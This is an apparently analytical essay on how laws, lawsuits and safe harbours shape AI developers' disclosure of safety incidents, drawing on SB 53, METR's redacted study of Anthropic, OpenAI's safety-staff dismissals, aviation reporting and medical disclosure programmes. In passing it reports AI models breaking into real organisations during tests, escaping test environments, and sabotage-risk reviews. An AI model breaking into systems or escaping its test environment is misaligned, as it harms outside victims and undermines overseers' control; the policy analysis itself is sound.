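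OpenAI had asked California to strengthen the law only three weeks earlier. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, pointed out that the company had opposed SB 53 before the Hugging Face break-in. The request may have been sincere, but it also suited OpenAI's commercial interests, because a stricter law would also bind its competitors, and a company disclosing an embarrassing incident would be less likely to be the only one doing so.

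On 15 November California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced the suit, which alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The allegation mainly concerns how OpenAI ran its tests and what it told people, so the suit reveals little about how strictly California will enforce the reporting duties in SB 53. It could still affect disclosure, because other developers may notice that the state sued OpenAI four months after the company itself reported the break-in. If Bonta's allegations are true, though, the state had good reason to sue, and companies would have little reason to test more carefully if the government never acted on what they disclosed.

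### The case against mandates

SB 53 largely avoids burdening small companies, which is a common objection to compulsory disclosure. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million must publish only basic facts about its model and report critical incidents, and the penalty clause applies only to large developers. The requirements do increase sharply at the threshold, so a company whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million must produce a framework, risk summaries and quarterly reports the following year. Different rules in New York and Europe add to the paperwork. But training a frontier model is so expensive that few of the affected companies could credibly claim they cannot afford the reporting.

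Trade secrets are a more serious problem. SB 53 lets a developer redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer has to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Hattingh, writing about the draft bills, explained that almost anything can be a trade secret if a company keeps it confidential and it is valuable because competitors do not know it. This can include knowledge of what does not work, or the fact that the company has achieved a certain capability. His example was an efficient new safety test that a competitor could copy from a description of its basic idea. The company could lawfully redact the whole test, so readers could not judge whether it was any good.

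A company can also call something a trade secret when its real reason for withholding it is embarrassment. Hattingh proposed that the attorney general review redactions, and that companies not be allowed to redact trade secrets that the public needs to know to understand a catastrophic risk. SB 53 as enacted contains neither safeguard.

Limits on redaction may become harder to add over time. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the US Supreme Court held that if the government published pesticide data that a company had submitted under a promise of secrecy, it would be taking the company's property. Data submitted without such a promise was not protected. In 2002 an appeals court went further and struck down a law on publishing the ingredients of tobacco products, because the industry had traditionally been able to keep them secret. If AI developers spend years redacting as they please, they may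 be able to argue that they reasonably expected to continue.

Critics can also argue that mandates encourage companies to disclose only the legal minimum. A developer that used to consider what readers would want to know may instead have lawyers draft its disclosures to meet the statute. Outside audits might have helped. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the enacted law does not require them.

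In 2026, Anthropic's September card and OpenAI's overview of Astra still included plenty that no law required. xAI's card for Grok 4.5 uses milder wording and emphasizes capabilities, so it looks more like a document written to satisfy a rule. A legal minimum probably increases disclosure most at companies that would otherwise publish nothing, but those companies are also the least likely to exceed it.

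### Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment

On 5 November 2026 METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had given METR training-run data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the study's main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase.

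The public could read that conclusion but not most of the reasons for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Mowshowitz, the removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

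Ding modelled this fear of helping rivals, and the redactions fit it. Anthropic let METR publish an alarming headline figure, which officials were far more likely to notice than details of training runs, and withheld the details that a rival laboratory could use. But a company would redact the same passages whether it feared a dangerous race or wanted to protect a commercial lead, so outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

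The redactions should not count as a sudden retreat from disclosure either. In March, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it saw five passages that were missing from the public version. By November Anthropic was redacting much more, but it had also shown METR far more, and a company that had refused access would have had nothing to redact.

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report sounded more certain than the company was. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated from one of the company's indicators that the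 acceleration was 1.97, a trivial difference from two. Anthropic could have included the sentence about uncertainty and still protected its training methods from competitors. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

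SB 53 would have done little about any of this, because its redaction rules apply to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law, not to an outside evaluator's study. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least knew what kind of evidence was missing. Mowshowitz, who praised Anthropic for allowing the study, wanted Congress to subpoena the full version. That would inform officials without helping competitors, if Congress kept it confidential.

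### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had engaged to conduct an independent audit of it. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the details or link the dismissals to METR.

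The three gave differing accounts of why OpenAI dismissed them. Korbak said the company told him verbally, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed the company had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

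In a joint letter on 8 October, they denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of Astra to the press. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access. OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Chan also reported the letter's claim that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

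Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the public evidence why it dismissed the staff. Wang's account does not involve METR, which counts against the idea that OpenAI was simply punishing contact with an evaluator. A company is also entitled to discipline staff who mishandle confidential information, even for the sake of safety. But OpenAI has not explained which rule Korbak broke by talking to an organisation it had asked him to talk to. The dismissals did not prevent METR from disclosing the break-in, since it had already published a detailed report in late August, but they could affect how freely staff speak to the next auditor.

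SB 53's whistleblower protection would help in only some disputes of this kind. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported criticism that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. An employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. The employee may disclose the information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The law does not list journalists or outside evaluators, so it does not specifically protect a conversation with an evaluator such as METR, even if the employer arranged it.

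The law strongly protects employees whose disclosures qualify. An employee has to show only that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. A court deciding whether to intervene early must also consider the chilling effect on other employees.

This effect could occur even if OpenAI acted in good faith. If the three did break its rules, colleagues who do not know which rules may still avoid frank conversations with auditors that might resemble the offence. OpenAI could reduce this risk by telling staff which communications with evaluators it permits, without publishing anything about the three individuals.

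## Aviation and medicine, where reports are protected from punishment

Pilots and doctors, like AI developers, often know about dangerous mistakes that nobody else would discover. Aviation authorities and some hospitals have tried to make it safer to admit them. Hudson's *Drawing the Line* gives three reasons why people in aviation may not report: they fear looking unprofessional, have news that people in authority do not want to hear, or fear prosecution for something they admitted voluntarily. A safe harbour mainly addresses the fear of prosecution.

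### The US Aviation Safety Reporting System

The American reporting system originated after an airliner's crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and crashed into a mountain. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* recounts that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same instruction and barely missed the mountain. That airline warned its own crews but not other airlines.

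The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in April 1975. After six months it had received no reports, according to the pilots' association AOPA. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, and the pilots' union insisted that someone else receive the reports. The space agency NASA, which had no such power and already employed specialists in human error, took over that role. The FAA's deputy administrator also pushed for strong immunity for people who reported, so the switch to NASA was probably only part of the reason reports began to arrive.

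Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA handles a report as follows:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes the event on a form, which includes a strip with the reporter's identity.
2. NASA screens the form. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, with the names still attached.
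3. For all other reports, NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it to the reporter without keeping a copy. Until then, staff can use it to contact the reporter with questions.
4. NASA deletes anything else that could identify the reporter or anyone named in the report.
5. NASA alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards, again without names, and publishes periodic findings.

The FAA promises not to ask NASA for these reports, and a regulation prohibits it from using them to punish anyone, except in cases of crime or accident. But the FAA may learn of the same violation in another way. The returned strip then works rather like an insurance policy, because it proves that the pilot filed a report. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

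- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of competence or qualifications.
- The FAA has not found the pilot to have broken its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot became aware of it or should have.

NASA received its millionth report in March 2012 and was getting more than 60,000 a year, according to the business aviation group NBAA (2012). The system's director said that NASA had never violated a reporter's confidentiality. She also said the reports had helped lead to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which prohibits crews from doing nonessential tasks during critical stages of a flight. The numbers show that people trust the system, but they don't measure how many mistakes still go unreported.

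### Denmark's law of 2001

In 2000, the head of the Danish air traffic controllers' association said on national television that her members rarely reported aircraft coming too close together because they feared punishment. The authorities had prosecuted controllers before. Sweden had about as much civilian air traffic as Denmark but recorded considerably more incidents. The Danish parliament unanimously passed a new law in May 2001.

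The law made reporting compulsory and failure to report punishable by a fine. In return, it gave immunity to anyone who reported an incident within 72 hours. The immunity did not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Breaching the confidentiality of a report was an offence. Journalists could not obtain the reports under freedom of information law, but the regulator had to publish statistics based on them twice a year.

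Naviair, which employs Denmark's air traffic controllers, received 15 reports in the year before the reporting system started and 980 in the year after, according to its contribution to *Establishment of ‘Just Culture’ Principles in ATM Safety Data Reporting and Assessment*, guidance for air traffic services. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) gives the regulator's figures, which are of a similar size. About 24% of the 3,617 reports from all parts of aviation in 2002, or roughly 870, concerned air traffic.

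The jump from 15 to 980 greatly exaggerates the effect of immunity, because controllers now had to report many kinds of event that they previously did not have to report. Naviair recommends comparing only losses of separation, in which aircraft come too close together, since controllers had to report these both before and after the law. Reports of these incidents, for which controllers had previously faced punishment, still roughly tripled, from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50 two years later.

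Naviair's managers also wrote to every controller in support of the reporting system, and its investigators held briefings to answer doubts about confidentiality. According to GAIN Working Group E, an aviation safety group, Naviair introduced electronic forms, set up a new investigation department and told people who filed reports what it had concluded. The group warned that staff would regard reporting as a "paper-pushing" exercise if they got no useful feedback. In the earlier calculation, feedback raises g, the value of a useful official response, while immunity lowers r, the expected harm from hostility. The Danish figures do not distinguish these two effects from each other or from the effect of the threat of a fine.

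The law also used pilots and controllers as checks on one another. If a pilot reported a controller's mistake, the controller kept immunity only by reporting it too. In the earlier example of an unreported incident, a developer lost 5 units by reporting and an expected 2 by staying silent. If a second witness raises the chance of discovery from one in ten to one in two, the expected loss from silence rises to 10, and reporting becomes the better choice even without immunity. AI developers rarely have such a witness unless an outside evaluator takes part in the test.

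Immunity did not protect Danish aviation from bad publicity. When the regulator published its first statement based on the reports, most of the media focused more on how unsafe Danish aviation appeared than on the new system. Naviair warned that the safest companies would at first look like the most dangerous because they were willing to collect more reports. AI developers that publish long system cards have the same problem.

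### The University of Michigan's disclosure programme

Before 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals and clinics usually handed a patient's claim for compensation to a defence lawyer. In July 2001 they began investigating each claim themselves. They admitted any medical error they found and offered compensation. If they found none, they explained why and defended the case vigorously. By February 2003 the programme also covered injuries that staff reported before any patient complained.

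*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared claims from before July 2001 with claims from after February 2003. The average monthly rate of new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters, and the rate of lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. Total liability costs fell by 59% as a share of the health system's revenue. The study mainly measured what admitting errors cost the hospitals, which corresponds to r, and found no sign that disclosure had raised their costs.

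The study had no control group, and some of its authors worked for the health system. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, which had restricted malpractice suits in 1994. The hospitals' actuaries had allowed for outside trends and forecast a stable rate of claims, but the actual rate was more than 25% lower than they forecast. This is some evidence that the programme helped, though such forecasts can easily be wrong.

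Staff also reported more incidents internally, with 15,650 reports in the 2008 financial year compared with 2,660 in 2001. However, reports had already risen sevenfold between 1998 and 2001, so the programme cannot be the only cause of the increase. The programme did protect individual doctors, because the health system had its own insurance company and generally settled in its own name, so a settlement rarely put a doctor into the national database of malpractice payments.

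Later studies are mostly favourable. According to the patient-safety site PSNet, a comparison of four other hospitals that had adopted similar programmes with matched controls found a positive or neutral effect on every measure. *Medical apology laws don't reduce malpractice lawsuits* (Lesaca, 2026) describes a study of a Tennessee hospital where claims fell by 42% relative to the rest of the state. It also cites a 2026 review that found such programmes lowered legal costs or left them unchanged, but found limited evidence that they improved safety.

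### State apology laws

Thirty-nine American states have laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court. Fields, Mello and Kachalia note in *Apology laws and malpractice liability* (2020) that most of these laws protect only expressions of sympathy, such as "I'm sorry this happened". Only a minority of states also protect a doctor's admission that she gave the wrong drug.

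McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, tested the laws using a large malpractice insurer's data on about 90% of the country's physicians in one specialty from 2004 to 2011. For physicians who regularly performed surgery, the laws had no substantial effect on claims or payments. For the others, the laws raised the probability of a lawsuit to almost one and a half times the national average and also raised average payments.

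McMichael and colleagues' explanation is that surgical patients are more likely to know the risks already, while other patients may first learn from the apology that something went wrong. The law keeps the apology out of court, but the patient can still sue and look for other evidence. The researchers therefore advised physicians to apologise only as part of a full disclosure programme.

The review *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* cites an earlier, more encouraging study by Ho and Liu, in which payments were 13% lower in states with apology laws. But Ho and Liu used a public database that omitted claims ending without payment, so they could not count everyone who sued. Both studies relied on malpractice data, which do not show whether doctors apologised more often.

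After an admission, the Michigan programme investigated, explained and paid compensation, whereas an apology law changes only what a jury may hear. Like an apology law, a safe harbour that removes one minor penalty could leave those who rely on it worse off than if they had kept quiet.

### Features that could carry over to AI

It would be useful to send incident reports to a neutral body that has technical expertise but no power over contracts, exports or prosecutions. The White House task force demanded incident reports without offering a safe harbour, and California may pass reports on to federal officials, so neither meets this standard. A penalty for breaking confidentiality, like Denmark's, would make a promise of neutrality easier to believe.

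The American deadline also suits AI incidents because, like California's, it can run from discovery, and a company may not notice an incident for months. The rule's words "or should have" mean that a company cannot get relief if it deliberately avoids looking. Anthropic told Philadelphia police about the false murder tip nine days after finding it, so it would have met the 10-day limit unless officials decided that it should have noticed sooner. It would have missed the Danish limit of 72 hours from the event by more than two months.

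Excluding deliberate acts is sensible too, but officials would have to judge the developer's intentions, not the model's. When a model breaks into a real company during a misconfigured test, the developer's mistake may be inadvertent even though the model acted recklessly. A developer that released a model knowing its safeguards had failed should get no relief. Cases of carelessness are harder. GAIN Working Group E reported that New Zealand's aviation regulator believed many people hesitated to report because the law punished carelessness, and that the regulator wanted to reserve punishment for recklessness.

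Two other conditions of the American system would need changing. One requires five years without a violation, which a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests could hardly manage. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins within six weeks in 2026. The other excludes accidents, which would rule out many of the incidents officials most want to hear about, since break-ins affect real victims. An unchanged copy of the system would mainly cover near misses, such as a model that escapes its test environment without harming anyone.

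### Obstacles to a safe harbour for AI developers

Confidentiality would be hard to copy in AI because there are so few frontier developers. Denmark had more than 6,000 licence holders, so removing a name usually hid the person. An account of Claude applying for visas would be easy to trace to Anthropic even without the company's name. A summary that combined several companies' reports might protect the companies, but it would leave out the details that make a report useful to other developers.

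A waiver also works only if the reporter has broken a rule and faces a penalty for it. A developer that finds its model can help make a weapon has usually broken no rule, so there is no penalty to waive. An aviation-style waiver would not have stopped Sacks from posting on X. The FAA still acts on a hazard when it spares the pilot who reported it, and a government could not reasonably promise to leave a dangerous model on sale because its developer had been honest about it.

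Even when penalties are waived, pilots have a strong reason to be careful, because they are on the aircraft. Most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company, while the company earns money from releasing it. Waiving penalties would therefore weaken a developer's incentive to prevent harm more than it weakens a pilot's.

The Michigan programme is a closer parallel in this respect, because an organisation admitted its own errors to the people it had harmed. Anthropic did something similar when it notified the organisations its models had broken into. But a hospital tells one family what happened and can offer compensation. A system card also reaches competitors, hostile officials and journalists, and a developer cannot settle with all of them.

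Most importantly, both aviation schemes protect private notification. A safe harbour that did the same for AI developers could give officials more information and the public less. In the earlier example of a single finding, publishing was worth 0 to a developer and private notification was worth 1. If the protection covered published findings and cut the harm from hostility from 5 to 3, publishing would be worth 2 and the developer would choose it. Officials could, for instance, promise not to cite a published test result as a reason to distrust the company that reported it, while keeping the power to restrict the model.

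Aviation also has schemes for companies. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) is for aircraft designers and manufacturers that choose to report their own apparent breaches of the rules. This is a better model for AI developers than a scheme for pilots, but it too covers rule-breaking disclosed to a regulator.

At an AI company, the engineers and safety researchers most resemble pilots. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), employees of airlines and repair stations report safety problems through their own company's scheme. The FAA is a partner in each scheme, and a third party such as a union usually is too. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* lists 767 such schemes at 262 operators. An AI developer could make a similar agreement with its staff and an outside evaluator. Such an agreement could have established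 in advance which conversations with METR were safe for OpenAI's employees.

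## Social media and listed companies, where internal findings are used in court

In American courts, employees' written findings can become evidence against their company, roughly the opposite of aviation's safe harbour. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, lost two trials in March 2026 in which jurors saw its internal documents. Shareholders also sue listed companies over what managers disclosed or left out, and accounting researchers have measured how managers respond.

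### Research at Meta after the 2021 leak

In autumn 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Meta, told Congress about internal company material she had leaked. According to *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), she disclosed how Meta's products contributed to mental health problems among teenagers, including body dysmorphia and self-harm.

Jason Sattizahn studied user safety at Meta from 2018 to 2024. He and Cayce Savage, who led the company's research on young people's safety in virtual reality (VR), told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that Meta had responded to the leak by restricting research. Each had to clear work with a company lawyer. Savage wrote in *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025) that she wanted to measure how many children experienced harms such as bullying and sexual solicitation in VR, but that Meta would not allow it. Scrutiny increased so much after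 she issued her reports in early 2022 that she doubted she could have issued them a year later.

Sattizahn said that lawyers interfered at every stage of a study. They controlled the topics and the questions, stopped some projects, softened or deleted findings in finished reports, and had recordings and notes destroyed. In one of his surveys, 44% of VR users reported some kind of harm in the previous three weeks, most often rudeness. Harm had caused anxiety or stress for 47% of women and 23% of men. He wrote that Meta then removed the questions about psychological harm from his research because it considered the answers too "risky" to know.

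Documents support part of this account. After the leak, Meta set new rules for research on "sensitive" topics, including children and harassment, according to internal papers first reported by the Washington Post and summarised in AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025). The company advised researchers to avoid words such as "illegal". Meta denied suppressing research. Spokeswoman Dani Lever called the allegations a "predetermined and false narrative" based on cherry-picked examples, said the company stood by its researchers' work, and pointed to its protections for young users.

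The rules and the first-hand accounts are good evidence that Meta controlled its research more tightly after 2021, but weaker evidence that it did less research overall. Meta had sold VR headsets for eight years before Savage became its first researcher dedicated to children's safety in VR in 2022, after the leak. She wrote that Meta built parental controls for VR only because of pressure from regulators. Outside scrutiny may therefore have led Meta both to start studying the problem and to limit what its researchers could find.

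Fear of officials was probably only one of Meta's motives. Managers told researchers that the restrictions would keep them out of future leaks, which could hurt the company in the press and in court as well as in Congress. Savage said Meta had another reason not to count underage users: if it acknowledged them, it would have to remove them under a federal children's privacy law, and so report fewer users to its shareholders. A duty that applies only to what a company knows gives it a reason not to find out. The American pilots' scheme avoids this by also counting what the pilot should have known.

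Savage worried that her testimony would put former colleagues and the whole field of user research at Meta at risk. That was a prediction of what the company might do, not evidence that it did so. The claim that the 2026 verdicts will make companies do less research is also a prediction. The restrictions that she and Sattizahn described date from 2021 to 2024, so the verdicts cannot have caused them.

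### Internal documents in the New Mexico and Los Angeles trials

On 24 March 2026 a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), the jury found that Meta had broken state law by misleading users about safety and failing to protect children. *Meta hit with $375 million fine in child exploitation case* (Kapoor, 2026) reported that the jury also concluded the company had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. Jurors examined internal correspondence and reports on child safety and heard from executives, engineers, former employees and outside experts, according to CBS News. Internal findings are especially useful in a case about misleading users because jurors can compare them with what the company told the public.

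The next day a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified in court as KGM, had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. Her lawyers argued that the companies had deliberately made their services addictive and knew they were harming young people. The companies replied that complex mental health problems could not be blamed on their services. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), the lawyers showed the jury documents in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and other executives described efforts to attract and keep children and teenagers. These documents seem to be mainly evidence of business strategy, so research findings probably mattered less here than in New Mexico.

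The jury awarded KGM $3 million in compensation, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) describes the suit as being about the companies' failure to warn of the risks of using their platforms. Publishing unfavourable research could have helped them defend against that claim.

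In both trials, the plaintiffs objected to what the companies had not told the public. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Verdicts Highlight the Role of Meta and YouTube’s Design* summarises the institute's comparison of internal documents from American lawsuits with the risk reports that Meta and TikTok publish under European law. The internal data were consistently less reassuring than the published reports. For example, Meta had accurately predicted that 99% of teenagers would not turn on an optional reminder to take a break. In 2023, Meta found that an Instagram feature had recommended adult groomers to nearly two million minors in three months.

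A company can close such a gap by publishing more or by finding out less. Suppose that publishing an unfavourable finding causes a loss of 5 units through bad publicity. Hiding it carries a 30% chance that a court will uncover it and impose a loss of 40, which is an expected loss of 12. Never doing the research carries an expected loss of 3, because a court may still rule that the company should have known. The risk of a lawsuit makes publishing better for the company than hiding the finding, but not doing the research is better still. To make publishing the best choice, the law would have to raise the expected loss from not doing the research above 5 or reduce the loss from publishing below 3.

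Meta's costs are still uncertain. The Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026). Axios linked the case to more than 2,000 pending lawsuits. If each ended in a $6 million award, the total would exceed $12 billion, though many plaintiffs may lose or settle for less. A scholar interviewed by the Harvard Gazette (2026) compared the litigation with the suits against tobacco and opioid companies and said that a master settlement covering most of the claims becomes more attractive as the risk accumulates. Another trial began in August, in which Meta could face damages of up to $1 trillion (Hutchinson, *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?*, 2026).

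### What companies publish after shareholders sue

Securities lawsuits allow better measurement because there are hundreds of them and companies' public forecasts are easy to count. In a typical class action, investors who bought shares during a certain period claim that managers misled them or failed to disclose bad news in time.

Rogers and Van Buskirk (2008), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, studied 827 shareholder lawsuits over disclosure filed between 1996 and 2005. After being sued, the companies were less likely than before to forecast their earnings or hold a conference call about them. Their forecasts covered shorter periods, less often included numbers, and gave wider ranges when they did. Later earnings announcements surprised investors more. These changes occurred even though Congress had given companies more protection from such suits in 1995.

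But shareholders usually sue after bad news and a fall in the share price. A company in trouble might publish fewer forecasts even if nobody sued, perhaps because its business has become harder to predict. Rogers and Van Buskirk found that the forecasts did not become less accurate, which counts against that explanation. They also controlled for changes of chief executive and for trends across the economy. Their comparison still cannot show what these companies would have published without a lawsuit.

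Companies can issue fewer forecasts without hiding bad news. Billings et al. (2021), in *Does litigation change managers’ beliefs*, examined 654 shareholder suits over earnings disclosures from 2001 to 2015 and compared the sued companies with similar ones that had not been sued. They also found fewer forecasts overall, but the decline came from forecasts that were positive or confirmed what investors already expected. Forecasts of bad news became more frequent and came earlier, especially at companies whose lawsuits had attracted more press attention. Many companies that had never issued forecasts began to do so.

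This is probably because these suits punish silence about bad news as well as false optimism. In 43% of them, plaintiffs complained that managers had given no warning at all. A manager who has been through such a case has good reason to warn investors sooner next time. An official who accuses an AI developer of fear-mongering instead gives the developer a reason to hold back warnings.

### State laws that made suits harder

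In *Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure*, Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018) studied a legal change that companies had not chosen. The change affected derivative suits, in which shareholders sue managers on the company's behalf for alleged wrongdoing such as self-dealing. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 American states passed "universal demand" laws, which require shareholders to ask the board of directors to sue before they do so themselves. Boards usually refuse, since most of the directors are often defendants. Before these laws, shareholders in many states could skip the request by showing that the directors could not judge it impartially.

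The researchers compared how disclosure changed over the same years at companies incorporated in states that passed the laws and at companies incorporated elsewhere. For example, if the first group went from 10 disclosures a year to 15 and the second from 10 to 12, the estimated effect would be three extra disclosures a year, because the other two would probably have happened anyway. The researchers measured three kinds of disclosure over which managers have considerable discretion.

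| Disclosure | Observations (one company in one year) | Estimated increase |
|---|---|---|
| Number of earnings forecasts | 30,873 | 12.13% |
| Length of managers' discussion of results in the annual report | 19,413 | 6.67% |
| Number of voluntary notices to investors between regular reports | 39,055 | 7.76% |

The forecast figure is on a logarithmic scale. At the sample average, it equals an increase of about 29% in the number of forecasts, or roughly one extra forecast per company every four years. Companies issued more forecasts of both good and bad news, and their forecasts became more precise. The effect appeared mainly at companies that had faced a higher risk of derivative suits or operated in less predictable industries, as the theory of costly disclosure would suggest.

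This design is better evidence of causation than comparing companies before and after a lawsuit. A company's own troubles can lead to both a lawsuit and fewer forecasts, but they don't cause a state to change its law. Companies in other states show what would probably have happened without the change. The researchers also found no significant increase in disclosure in the year before a law took effect. An increase that early would have suggested another cause.

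However, this design can show how companies respond to a lower risk of being sued only if the laws reduced that risk. Bourveau and colleagues relied on an earlier estimate that derivative suits fell by a third. Donelson, Kettell and colleagues (2022), in *The need to validate exogenous shocks*, collected derivative suits against American public companies from 1996 to 2015 and found that the laws had no meaningful effect on them. Their co-author Toynbee (2021), in *The Need to Validate Exogenous Shocks*, explained that such suits were rare in the adopting states before and after the change, and that not all of those states enforced the requirement. The team did find changes in some company behaviour, but the results depended on small choices in the statistical model, and several of the changes began before the laws.

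Disclosure depends much more on what a penalty is for than on how large the general threat of punishment is. *Shareholder litigation risk and the information environment* (2023) reports that companies voluntarily disclosed less after a court ruling reduced the risk of class actions, but more after the state laws made derivative suits harder. The study's explanation is that class actions concern disclosure itself, while derivative suits can concern any kind of misconduct. Reducing the penalty for poor disclosure may therefore lead to less disclosure, while reducing the risk of other lawsuits may make managers more willing to speak.

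### The SEC's case against SolarWinds

In 2020 hackers compromised Orion, the main product of the software company SolarWinds. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown. According to *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum and Rudawski, 2025), the SEC alleged fraud and internal control failures, based on the company's statements about its security practices and its disclosures after the attack.

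The case worried security chiefs. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports fears in the industry that the SEC would "weaponize" candid internal risk assessments and so discourage staff from documenting weaknesses. An investigator who wants to show that a public statement about security was false will look for a memo in which an employee wrote that it was, and can then use the memo against the employer. In this case the SEC had also sued the security chief personally. AI developers' safety teams could worry in the same way about unpublished test results, since opponents have already cited even Anthropic's published risk statements against the company.

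The SEC's position is reasonable too. If a company tells customers that its security is strong while its own engineers document serious faults, customers and investors need protection from the false statement. Keeping internal assessments out of court would make such cases much harder to prove. The company can avoid the problem without silencing its engineers by making its public claims match what they report. But engineers rarely control those claims, so one who wants to stay out of trouble may find it easier to write less.

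A court dismissed the lesser claims in 2024 and left only fraud claims, according to Freshfields' *SEC seeks dismissal of cybersecurity disclosure case against SolarWinds*. In July 2025 the parties told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle, but on 20 November the SEC dropped the case permanently. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the dismissal as an exercise of the agency's discretion, so it did not decide whether such cases deter candour. SolarWinds' chief executive said the dismissal confirmed that his team had "acted with integrity throughout". Nobody in the dispute produced a count of risk assessments before and after the SEC sued, so the fear that security chiefs would write less remains a prediction. The two years of litigation could have discouraged some of them even though the SEC dropped the case.

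### How far lawsuits resemble official accusations

A company can estimate the cost of a typical securities suit fairly well. In Billings et al.'s sample, courts dismissed 53% of the cases and 46% ended in a settlement, with a median payment of $9.5 million. A company facing an average suit might expect to pay about $4.4 million plus legal fees, and to be distracted for several years. It can see the allegation, present evidence and appeal.

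An official's accusation has no typical cost. Sacks's attack in 2025 cost Anthropic little, while the company expected the government's measures in 2026 to cost it billions of dollars. In the earlier example, a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing a $200 million contract had an expected cost of $2 million, less than the average suit. At one in ten, the expected cost is $20 million. Developers have few past cases to help them judge which figure is closer, and a cautious developer may assume the higher one. This uncertainty makes an official's accusation more like the pending claims against Meta than like an ordinary securities suit.

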